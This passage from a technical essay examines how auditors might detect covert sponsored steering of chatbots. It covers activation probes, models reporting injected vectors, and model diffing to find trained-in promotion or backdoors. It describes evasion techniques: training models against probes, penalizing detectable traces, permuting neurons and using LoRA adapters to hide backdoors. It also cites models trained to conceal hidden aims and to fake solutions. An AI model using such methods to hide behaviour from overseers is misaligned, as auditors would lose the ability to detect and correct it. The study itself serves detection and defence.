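Two systems that give the same answers, one because of a prompt and the other because of an edit, must therefore differ internally. This narrows the inference attribution problem that Camargo describes, at least for an auditor who can see the activations.

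The theorem doesn't give auditors a way to detect steering, though. It rules out an exact match but sets no minimum distance between a steered vector and the nearest ordinary one. Auditors also can't check every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. The theorem assumes activations are exact, but computers round them. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible values, fewer than the 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, so on a real computer some of those prompts must share a vector.

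An auditor who has the conversation, the weights and a recording of the activations can skip the search by running the unedited model on the same text and subtracting its activations from the recorded ones. Suppose the recording shows (3.8, 3.4, 5) at some token and the rerun gives (2, 1, 5). The difference is (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is three times the "promotes the Alder" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example. Because the text is the same, the layers before the edit compute the same numbers both times (apart from small rounding differences between machines), so the difference at the edited layer is the edit.

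The rerun would also expose the amplified neurons that Yun and colleagues propose to auction. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that edit, because amplification multiplies activations instead of adding a fixed vector. The weakness is that an operator with something to hide could hand over activations recorded during a clean run.

### Models that report being steered

An auditor might ask the model whether it is being steered, instead of taking recordings from the operator. Several groups have tested whether a model can report that someone has added a vector to its activations.

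Some ordinary models can detect edits to their activations, but not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject "thoughts" into it. When they injected the concept "all caps", the model immediately reported an injected thought, before the edit had changed any words from which it could have inferred this. It detected injections only some of the time. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported the injection in fewer than 32% of trials for 258 of 500 concepts.

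The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model reports an injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3% of injections by default. After they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Signs of the injection were visible in the residual stream even when the model denied it, but they faded in the last layers.

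A model may also detect an injection without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". For the Alder, that would mean detecting an injection without identifying the sponsor. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

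Training makes models considerably better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts such as "London". In three quarters of the detection examples, they injected a concept's vector about two thirds of the way through the layers, sometimes with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The other examples contained random noise or no injection. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. It had no false positives on clean inputs. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3% of the injections.

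Their analysis also explains which edits are easy to notice. If the ordinary activations vary around an average in a bell-shaped pattern, the strength of the evidence is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, α is the strength of the edit, v is its direction, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. In the simplest case, v has length 1 and the activations vary along it with a standard deviation of σ, independently of the other directions. The ratio is then α/σ. An edit of strength 1 gives a ratio of 10 if σ is 0.1, and 0.5 if σ is 2. A sponsor's edit would therefore be harder to detect along a direction in which the activations already vary a lot from one hotel question to the next. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero for edits weaker than α = 1 and above 90% by α = 2.

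The fine-tuned models detected vectors in a family of similar directions, not steering in general. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of vectors built by logistic regression, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the kind used in training. For equally long vectors built by principal component analysis, another standard method, the cosine similarity was 0.29 and the detection rate was 1%. Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that quite different edits can have practically the same effect on behaviour, so a model trained on one kind of vector could easily miss the kind an operator uses.

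The training also reduced Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only 90% of the weight changes kept detection at its full level but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. Across a range of strengths, steering pushed the original Gemma into a chosen wrong answer 14.1% of the time and the fine-tuned version 39.6% of the time.

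To use this method on a chatbot, the operator would have to serve the fine-tuned model to everybody, accept some loss of ability, and make sure the fine-tuning covers the kinds of edits a sponsor might buy. It would also have to ask the model about injections during real conversations and pass on the replies unaltered. An operator that steers in secret has no reason to do any of this. A regulator with the power to require it could more simply require trustworthy recordings and rerun the text.

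### When the influence arrives as text

If the operator writes "favour Alder hotels where suitable" into the system prompt, the resulting activations are ones a prompt can produce. Rerunning the model on the same text gives the same activations, so comparing the two runs would not reveal the instruction. The auditor has to interpret the activations, for instance with a probe that detects when a sponsor has changed the answer.

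Nobody appears to have published a probe trained on sponsored steering, or a sparse-autoencoder feature shown to track it. The evidence comes from related tasks, the closest of which is motivated reasoning, where a model chooses an answer because of a hint and then writes a justification that never mentions the hint. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using multiple-choice exam questions. Early in the written reasoning, probes on the residual stream could predict whether the model would follow the hint. At the end of the reasoning, they could also distinguish answers that matched the hint because of it from those the model would have given anyway.

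Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked each question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer already placed in the model's mouth, or a tag marking one choice as correct. They then sorted the hinted answers into three groups:

| Group | Without the hint | With the hint | In the hotel case |
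|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another choice | The hinted choice | The sponsor's instruction changes the recommendation to the Alder |
| Aligned | The hinted choice | The hinted choice | The model would have recommended the Alder anyway |
| Resistant | Another choice | The same other choice | The model recommends the guesthouse despite the instruction |

To judge a single recommendation, an auditor needs to separate motivated answers from aligned ones. In the first example, about 180 of the 300 Alder recommendations were motivated and about 120 were aligned.

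The researchers removed cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and they tested the probes on questions not used in training. Before the model had written anything, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would give 50%. Probes this accurate are useful for deciding which answers to examine first, but they are far too weak to support an accusation.

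Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text and judged whether the hint had decided the answer. The margin was smaller on Llama. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which answer the hint had favoured. For Qwen, on one set of exam questions with an expert's hint, accuracy at the best layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. A monitor that sampled the activations only in the middle could miss the hint. Across the tests on Qwen and Gemma, the probes still recovered the hinted answer accurately at the end when the model had not followed the hint. A probe can therefore recover a sponsor's name from the activations even when the sponsor didn't influence the answer.

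All these tests used multiple-choice questions with explicit hints. A hotel recommendation leaves the model much more freedom, and a sponsor's influence may be less explicit. Mirtaheri and Belkin also did not test whether the patterns their probes detect help cause the answer.

To label which cases were motivated, the researchers had to ask every question both ways and compare the answers, usually with random word choice turned off. An auditor training a probe for sponsorship would need the same kind of paired answers.

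### What a probe may really be reading

Suppose an auditor collects 500 conversations in which the system prompt promotes a hotel chain and 500 with no promotion, and trains a probe that separates them with 99% accuracy. The probe may have learned to detect that a sponsor changed the recommendation. But it could do as well by detecting the word "sponsored", the chain's name if it appears mostly in the sponsored half, or the topic if the other half contains recipes and homework.

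A probe for the word "sponsored" would raise many false alarms in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues. Every system prompt mentioned sponsors, so the probe would fire in every conversation, even though Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight in 28% of them. The probe would also miss a doctored web page that never uses the word.

Labels on sparse-autoencoder features can mislead in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, with the label "mentions of advertisements or promotions". The feature may track the letters "ad" at the start of a word more than the idea of advertising. Another automatic label for it reads "instances of the word 'ad'" along with phrases about advertising. The word pieces it makes most likely to come next include "verts" and "vertising", but also "hoc", "roit", "idas", "ieu", "elaide"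 and "obe", which follow "ad" in ad hoc, adroit, Adidas, adieu, Adelaide and adobe. An auditor who took the feature for a ready-made detector could miss a hidden recommendation for the Alder, which need not contain either those letters or the idea of advertising.

In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues measured how much such surface cues can matter. They tested probes that predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as making a booking. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right for 94.02% of ordinary requests and 60.45% of 220 requests with misleading wording. One of the misleading requests said that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and asked how many it listed. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the answer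 is in the question.

The probes had learned something beyond wording, since three classifiers that saw only the text got 36% to 39% of the misleading requests right. When the wording was misleading, the probes were still 97% accurate on whether a request would change anything, but 67% accurate on whether it needed processing, where guessing would score 50%. A high score on ordinary examples would therefore give an auditor little evidence that a sponsorship probe would work on a sponsor who avoids the usual words.

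### Controls for a sponsorship probe

An auditor can test each of these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Control | In the hotel case | What would expose a bad probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same brand, unsponsored | A traveller asks about the Alder, and nobody has promoted it | An alarm, which suggests that the probe reads the name or the topic |
| A sponsor named but ignored | The prompt promotes the Alder, but the model recommends the same guesthouse as before | An alarm, which suggests that the probe reads the instruction and not its effect |
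| Held-out brands | The auditor trains the probe on some hotel chains and tests it on others, then on headache pills | Silence, which suggests that the probe has memorised names |
| Causal ablation | The auditor removes the direction that the probe reads while the model writes | An unchanged recommendation, which suggests that the probe reads a by-product |

The hardest control to pass is probably the one where the model ignores the sponsor, because the text has every sign of sponsorship but the sponsorship doesn't affect the answer. The auditor should also include cases where the model would have recommended the Alder anyway.

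Testing on new material matters because detectors often depend on the examples they were trained on. Some of the text classifiers that Heineking and colleagues tested missed far more advertisements when newer models wrote them covertly. Activation probes may hold up better, but nobody has run the equivalent test on hidden sponsorship.

*Advising or Convincing?*, a study of advice by Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), shows that causal tests are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The researchers gave six models 220 contested questions, including choices between software products such as Django and FastAPI. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through.

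On public policy, Ministral 14B's advice followed the user's leaning almost perfectly. Yet a probe on the model's activations could recover the side the model itself had picked, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. The activations contained a preference that barely showed in the advice. The probe also worked across different kinds of request and on subjects absent from its training data, so it was detecting more than the vocabulary of one topic.

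Pradhan and colleagues then pushed the activations against the side each model had picked and scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive numbers favouring that side. The average for Qwen3.8-27B moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral also reversed, but Muse Glimmer 30B did not. An equally strong push in a random direction had no comparable effect, so the reversal wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. At full strength, about half of Ministral's replies were garbled and had to be excluded, but at half strength 96% were usable and the replies still moved the same way.

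Removing the direction left the replies unchanged, but pushing along it reversed the advice. From ablation alone, the researchers would have concluded that the direction had no effect. The model probably holds the same information in several places, so the rest of the network still works without one copy. Testing a sponsorship probe therefore requires both removing its direction and pushing along it, with random directions for comparison.

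The effect also depended on the request. When users asked the models to argue for a given side, the probe still detected each model's own preference, but the same push hardly changed the arguments. An auditor who confirms a probe's causal role in hotel comparisons therefore cannot assume the same role when a traveller asks for a packing list or a defence of package holidays.

This study tested the models' own preferences, not a sponsor's, and the probe may have partly measured something broader, such as how fully the model was playing its usual assistant role. But the study shows that the tests are practical on models of 14 to 30 billion parameters.

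### Active features that do nothing

An auditor using a sparse autoencoder will often begin with the features that are most active during a recommendation. Strong activity does not mean strong influence. A feature's effect depends on how active it is and on how sensitive the answer is to it:

influence ≈ f × ∂p/∂f

Here f is the feature's activity, p is the model's score for the answer it gave, and ∂p/∂f is the rate at which that score rises as the feature becomes more active. Suppose a feature for hotels has an activity of 8 and a rate of 0.001, while a feature for loyalty points has an activity of 2 and a rate of 0.05. Their influences are 0.008 and 0.10, so the loyalty points feature has about twelve times the influence, although it is only a quarter as active.

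Shu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), using Gemma 2 9B and reading questions that the model had answered correctly. When they switched off the ten most active features, 92% of the answers still matched exactly, compared with only 51% when they chose the ten features by the formula. When they switched off the less influential half of the features, 98% still matched.

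Liu and colleagues suggest selling control over features to advertisers, who could check that turning up "luxury" changes the answer. An auditor who only sees that the "luxury" feature is active can't tell whether it affected the answer. The feature may be active because the traveller mentioned a honeymoon, and the model may have recommended the Alder for its location.

### How many alarms would be right

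If steered answers are rare, even a well-tested probe would have the same trouble with false alarms as the text classifiers. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of steered answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that an operator steers 0.5% of all answers. Among 100,000 answers, 500 are steered, and the probe catches 475 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995. The share of alarms that are right is

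(0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) = 475 / 1,470 ≈ 32%

For nine in ten alarms to be right, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 0.05% of unsteered answers.

The 95% detection rate assumed in the hotel calculation is generous. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations. With those rates, a probe in the hotel calculation would catch 215 steered answers and still raise 995 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would be right.

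Having another model read the answers also produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as judges on ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial manipulation. When GPT-4.1 wasn't told which kind to look for, it missed 20% of the manipulative answers on average and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. At those rates, if 0.5% of answers were manipulative, only about 2% of the answers it flagged would be manipulative. The manipulation in the test was fairly overt, so a careful sponsor would probably be harder to catch.

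Probes make more sense as a first filter. They reuse activations the model has already computed, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they need about a millionth of the compute of a medium-sized language model acting as a monitor. For a given amount of compute, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results by sending the cases where the probe was least certain to a language model for a second look. For hidden sponsorship, the second look could compare answers with and without the suspected instruction or web page. A filter might become unreliable if developers also trained models against it. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that some but not all activation monitors fail under such training.

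The low share of correct alarms matters most when an auditor wants to show that a particular answer was steered. To find out whether an operator steers any answers, the auditor can count alarms. A clean system would set off about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 answers, and the steered one sets off 1,470. Chance would move the count by only about 30 either way, so the excess is too large to be chance if the clean rate really is 1.0%. The auditor has to know that it isn't 1.5%, and a different mix of questions could easily shift it by that much. To measure the rate properly, they would need the same chatbot answering the same kinds of questions with the sponsorship switched off.

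## Whether comparing two versions of a model reveals trained-in promotion

A developer can make a model favour the Alder by training it on answers that recommend the hotel. The preference is then in the weights, among billions of numbers that also hold everything else the model has learned. The system prompt contains nothing about hotels, and no one edits the activations at run time. Rerunning the model on the same text would expose such an edit, but here it gives the same activations because both runs use the altered weights.

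An auditor who has the model from before that training can compare the two versions, a method called model diffing. Its main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the sponsor. In Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, by contrast, auditors found almost nothing unless they already knew whom the model favoured.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use this effect in a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

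They run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each of the five positions j, they subtract and average:

δⱼ = average over all passages of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where h′ is the activation in the fine-tuned version and h the one in the original. Take two passages, one about football and one about tax, and vectors with three entries. On the first, the original gives (2, 1, 5) and the fine-tuned version (2.3, 1.4, 5.1). On the second, they give (0, 4, 1) and (0.3, 4.4, 0.9). The differences are (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, −0.1), which average to (0.3, 0.4, 0). Football and tax have dropped out, and the remainder is half of (0.6, 0.8, 0), the "promotes the Alder" direction from the earlier examples.

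A real auditor would not recognise that direction, so the next step is to translate δ into words using a technique called Patchscope. The auditor gives the model a prompt in which each line has a word, an arrow and the same word again, and replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ. The model then continues the pattern with words for whatever δ represents. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the type of test model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training.

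The third step adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model began generating text about tripling the risk and doubling the return.

Finally, an agent running on GPT-5 reads the words and the steered answers, guesses what the training was for, and may test its guess by questioning both versions. Minder and colleagues had another model grade each guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means the agent found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more requires specific details.

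| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 test models came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, six had been trained on bad advice, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and the agent identified that preference without asking a question. A developer could perhaps instill a preference for the Alder in the same way. The hotel's name would then not appear in the training data, but comparing the two versions of the model might reveal it.

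### When promotion is a small part of the training

The traces are clear partly because the training was narrow. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by making text about cakes more likely in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

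The researchers then kept 40,000 training documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents noticeably weakened the traces. When there were as many ordinary documents as training documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. This was partly because some models, especially a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or no traces.

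A developer selling a preference would presumably hide the examples in a large, ordinary round of training, which is much closer to the mixed case.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, their method subtracts the original model's logits (its raw scores for the possible next tokens) from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens that rose most. It then counts how often each token was recorded. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token that rose only by chance would be recorded about 30,000 × 100 / 150,000 = 20 times, so a count of 6,000 for the Alder's name would give the auditor a lead to investigate.

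These increases don't necessarily affect what the model writes. For example, the probability of "Alder" after "The recipe calls for" might rise from one in a billion to one in ten million, and no one reading the answers would notice.

This method found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training data. Agents given its word lists also guessed better.

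### Reading the weights themselves

Both methods run the models on some text, so they can miss a change that appears only on other text. Comparing the weights directly requires no text, but subtracting one version's weights from the other's leaves billions of small numbers to interpret.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this with a singular value decomposition, which splits the change in a weight matrix into simple parts:

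ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is the direction the layer writes into the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and each σ is the strength. Suppose the strongest part has v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 2. An input of (3, 7) has a component of 3 along v, so the training has added 2 × 3 = 6 units along u, a change of (3.6, 4.8). If u is a direction for the Alder, the auditor has found the promotion.

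They tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each matrix and flags any input whose activations lie unusually far along one of them. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, and in the ninth, it flagged two thirds. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary inputs.

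Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the public chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, using a language model to label each direction based on the conversations that activated it most. The word "marketing" appeared in the labels of two directions in OLMo and five each in Qwen and Llama, out of more than a thousand per model. People often ask chatbots to write marketing copy, and training a model to do so would leave the same kind of direction, so these labels are not evidence of hidden advertising.

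Three papers from November 2026 tested weight reading against harder cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the rival methods on the same five backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One copy is a good stand-in for product placement because it answers questions about classical music normally but works in a remark about whales. It mentioned whales in response to 79% of music questions and 2% of other questions.

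Each method ranked 72,558 words. The highest-ranked whale word came first with Diff Mining, fourth with the researchers' best weight-based method, and 61st with ADL's best published readout. The weight-based method estimates how a small shift along u would change the model's final output and identifies the words that would become more likely.

Then they trained a second version to hide the trace, with a penalty whenever it gave the whale words more than a one-in-a-million probability in answers to other questions. This version still mentioned whales in its answers to 80% of music questions. Diff Mining now ranked the whale words below 200th and ADL ranked them below 2,000th, while the weight-based method ranked one of them third.

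Weight-based methods have the opposite weakness. Reordering the neurons inside each layer doesn't change a model's behaviour, but it scrambles the subtraction of one version's weights from the other's. On another whale backdoor, this moved the best weight-based method from 1st place to 101st, while Diff Mining stayed at 1st. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use both kinds of method. A determined developer could presumably still use both disguises.

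The researchers also trained a harmless control version of each model on the same prompts with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high on the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and its target words ranked high on the control too. The scores overstate how well every method works, because the researchers knew which words to look up and backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

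In a second November paper, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model to write code for web requests. Some copies had a backdoor that sent the requests to a different address. A script condensed each copy's weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most, and GPT-6 Astra read the list along with a brief stating what the customer had ordered. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%).

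A simple script reading the same page did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra, and the difference could be chance. When GPT-6 Astra instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47. When it read the page, it missed all 48 backdoors that Bulut had added through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on top of an unchanged model. The comparison of outputs exposed 41 of those backdoors. LoRA adapters resemble the per-advertiser weights that Liu and colleagues suggested selling.

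The third paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the early layers. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same model gave similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore converts each token's score into the number of standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. On two small models, the top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For example, the method returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The detector flagged none of the six clean models. But an attacker who penalized the detector's score during training defeated it completely, and the backdoor kept working.

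| Method | What the auditor needs | Result | Harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of both versions | Broad subject found for 91% of 33 models | No false-alarm rate |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Every token's score in both versions | Beat ADL at every mixture | No false-alarm rate |
| Best weight-based method (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of both versions | Target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests | Target not ranked high for four of five backdoors |
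| One-page summary (Bulut) | Weights of both versions, dozens of clean fine-tunes, the customer's brief | 40 of 47 flagged | 7 of 320 flagged |
| Trigger search (Khilar) | Weights of both versions, about five clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 flagged |

### Auditing games and their successors

In these studies, the researchers knew what they had planted. An auditing game is a fairer test, because one group plants a behaviour and others look for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. They taught a model about 52 invented quirks of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and gave it the hidden aim of exploiting those quirks. One quirk was that reward models give higher grades to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to conceal all this. Sheshadri,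 Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public replica of that model, a single pass found words linked to at least a third of the 52 quirks, including "chocolate". The results depended on the reference text. For a quirk involving colour words in Spanish answers, the method listed colours only when the reference text included Spanish. An auditor checking for hotel promotion should therefore run the comparison on travel writing as well as on random web pages.

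Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue and needed no access to the target's internals. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The strongest were one kind of steering and a model trained to describe activations in words. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

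The white-box tools in AuditBench examined a single model without subtracting an earlier version. Its results therefore provide little evidence about diffing, even though they seem to contradict the ADL results, where access to activations made an enormous difference. AuditBench does show that an agent can fail to use the evidence it has. In one case, sparse autoencoder features clearly pointed to programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was faking solutions to them.

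Results on planted behaviours also depend on how the researchers planted them. Models that had learned from documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models that had learned from examples of it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found large differences of this kind even between models that displayed the behaviour equally strongly. Some test models also barely show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than an untouched model.

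No published test model appears to have a paid brand preference trained into it. AuditBench's closest example is a model that subtly promotes itself, a behavior the agent found reliably just by chatting with it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, includes some that write negatively about a named target whenever it comes up. A hotel chain might pay for such behavior against a rival. Srivastav and colleagues studied commercial manipulation, but they produced it by giving instructions to unmodified models, so comparing weights would reveal no change.

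### A fine-tune that favours the Alder

The auditor's task is easiest when a developer fine-tunes a model on 3,000 travel answers that all recommend the Alder, and on nothing else. ADL would probably return words such as "hotel", "stay" and "booking", and the steered model might set its barista joke in a hotel lobby. The auditor could infer the subject of the fine-tuning data from these outputs.

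Identifying the brand is harder than identifying the subject. If the model splits the name into "Al" and "der", a list of single tokens may contain "Al", which also begins Alabama and Albert. Diff Mining's list for one of the whale backdoors had this problem, with "wh", "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk" below "whale". If the list doesn't identify the hotel brand, the auditor would have to ask both versions for hotel recommendations and count the names. A few hundred questions could be enough, because the auditor already has a suspected subject.

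If the developer mixed the 3,000 answers into 297,000 ordinary ones, they would make up only 1% of the training data. In the backdoor studies by Petrowitsch and colleagues and by Bulut, the planted examples made up at least 4% of the data, and usually far more. At 1%, the strongest directions in the weight change would mostly reflect the ordinary answers, and the direction related to the Alder could easily rank below them. Nobody has measured how far below.

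The preference might also depend on the question. If the developer trained the model to favour the Alder only for honeymoons, Khilar's method might return "honeymoon", so the auditor would know what to ask about. But it might also return "honeymoon" for a harmless fine-tune on wedding travel. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this problem with their own trigger search, which ranked some trigger words just as high for the harmless twins. A high rank shows that training made the model sensitive to a word, but the auditor still has to test what the word does.

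If the sponsor had paid for framing, the lists might contain "spa" and "pool" and no brand at all.

Suppose the comparison shows conclusively that a round of training in June made the model recommend the Alder more often. At least three explanations fit this finding. The chain may have openly ordered a booking assistant for its own website. The developer may have licensed a travel magazine's archive for its prose, and the magazine's writers happened to love the Alder. Or the chain may have paid for a secret preference in a general chatbot. If the training examples and settings were the same in all three cases, the weights would be the same too, so no method of reading them could tell the cases apart.

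In Bulut's experiment, GPT-6 Astra was given a brief that asked only for better code, and it put the probability of a hidden, security-relevant change in one model at 93%. When the brief said that the customer wanted requests to go to the new address, it found the same change on the same page but put the probability at 5%. Across all 47 backdoored models, briefs like the second reduced the number flagged from 40 to one.

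Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, which is reasonable when a company checks work it ordered from a supplier. Users of a public chatbot never see a brief, so their closest equivalent is the developer's public promise, such as OpenAI's commitment that ads do not influence answers. A trained-in preference for an advertiser would break that promise, but the auditor would still have to rule out the magazine archive as the cause of the preference.

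### The need for a clean earlier version

All these comparisons need a second model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and its detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

The earlier version can be one from well before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with the raw text predictor from which the developer had built the chatbot. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then included all the chatbot training. For a model with open weights, an auditor can therefore often use the public base version. But those fine-tunes were narrow, and a diluted preference might well be lost among the other changes from chatbot training.

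The earlier version has to be free of the promotion. If the developer had already added articles praising the Alder to the original training text, both versions would favour the hotel and the subtraction would remove the evidence. If a later round of training then weakened the preference, the comparison would show a shift away from the Alder, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that somebody had paid to harm the chain.

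For closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, outsiders don't have the weights of either version. Diff Mining needs the least access, but it still requires the scores of all tokens from both versions, and the two must split text into tokens in the same way. An outsider who saved a chatbot's answers last spring can compare them with today's, but this again compares only answers. The operator may have changed the system prompt or the search tool in the meantime, so a difference may not come from training.

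The developer has the training data, the order for the work and any earlier versions it kept. It could run all of these methods in an afternoon, or let an independent auditor run them under supervision without releasing the weights. The auditor would have to trust that the earlier version it received is the real one, unless it could check the weights against a hash that the developer published at the time, before anyone had a reason to ask for one. Camargo proposes publishing such hashes for running systems.

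## Whether a bought preference can be told from a learned one

The travel magazine whose writers loved the Alder was invented, but ordinary training does leave models with strong brand preferences, and nothing suggests that anyone paid for them. This makes the no-intervention baseline hard to define, because several versions of a model could represent how it would have behaved without the influence.

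### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

Most language models answer "Nike" when a user asks them to name a running shoe brand, but "Brooks" when the user asks for a recommendation. Parikh (2026) measured this gap across 102 models and 42 product categories in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. Each model was asked to name, choose or recommend a single brand, eight times per verb in each category. In a separate conversation, repeated four times, a user asked for recommendations and then asked which one the model would pick.

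The answers moved further from the market leader as the question called for more judgment. Across the panel, the most common brand under "name" differed from the most common brand under "choose" in 6 of the 42 categories, under "recommend" in 16, and in the final pick in 26. Singapore Airlines replaced Delta, Firefox replaced Chrome, and Hyatt replaced Marriott. The named brands are market leaders, while the picked ones are mostly smaller and more specialist. The models could still produce the leaders' names, since a model's own named brand appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists, but it was the model's pick only 31% of the time.

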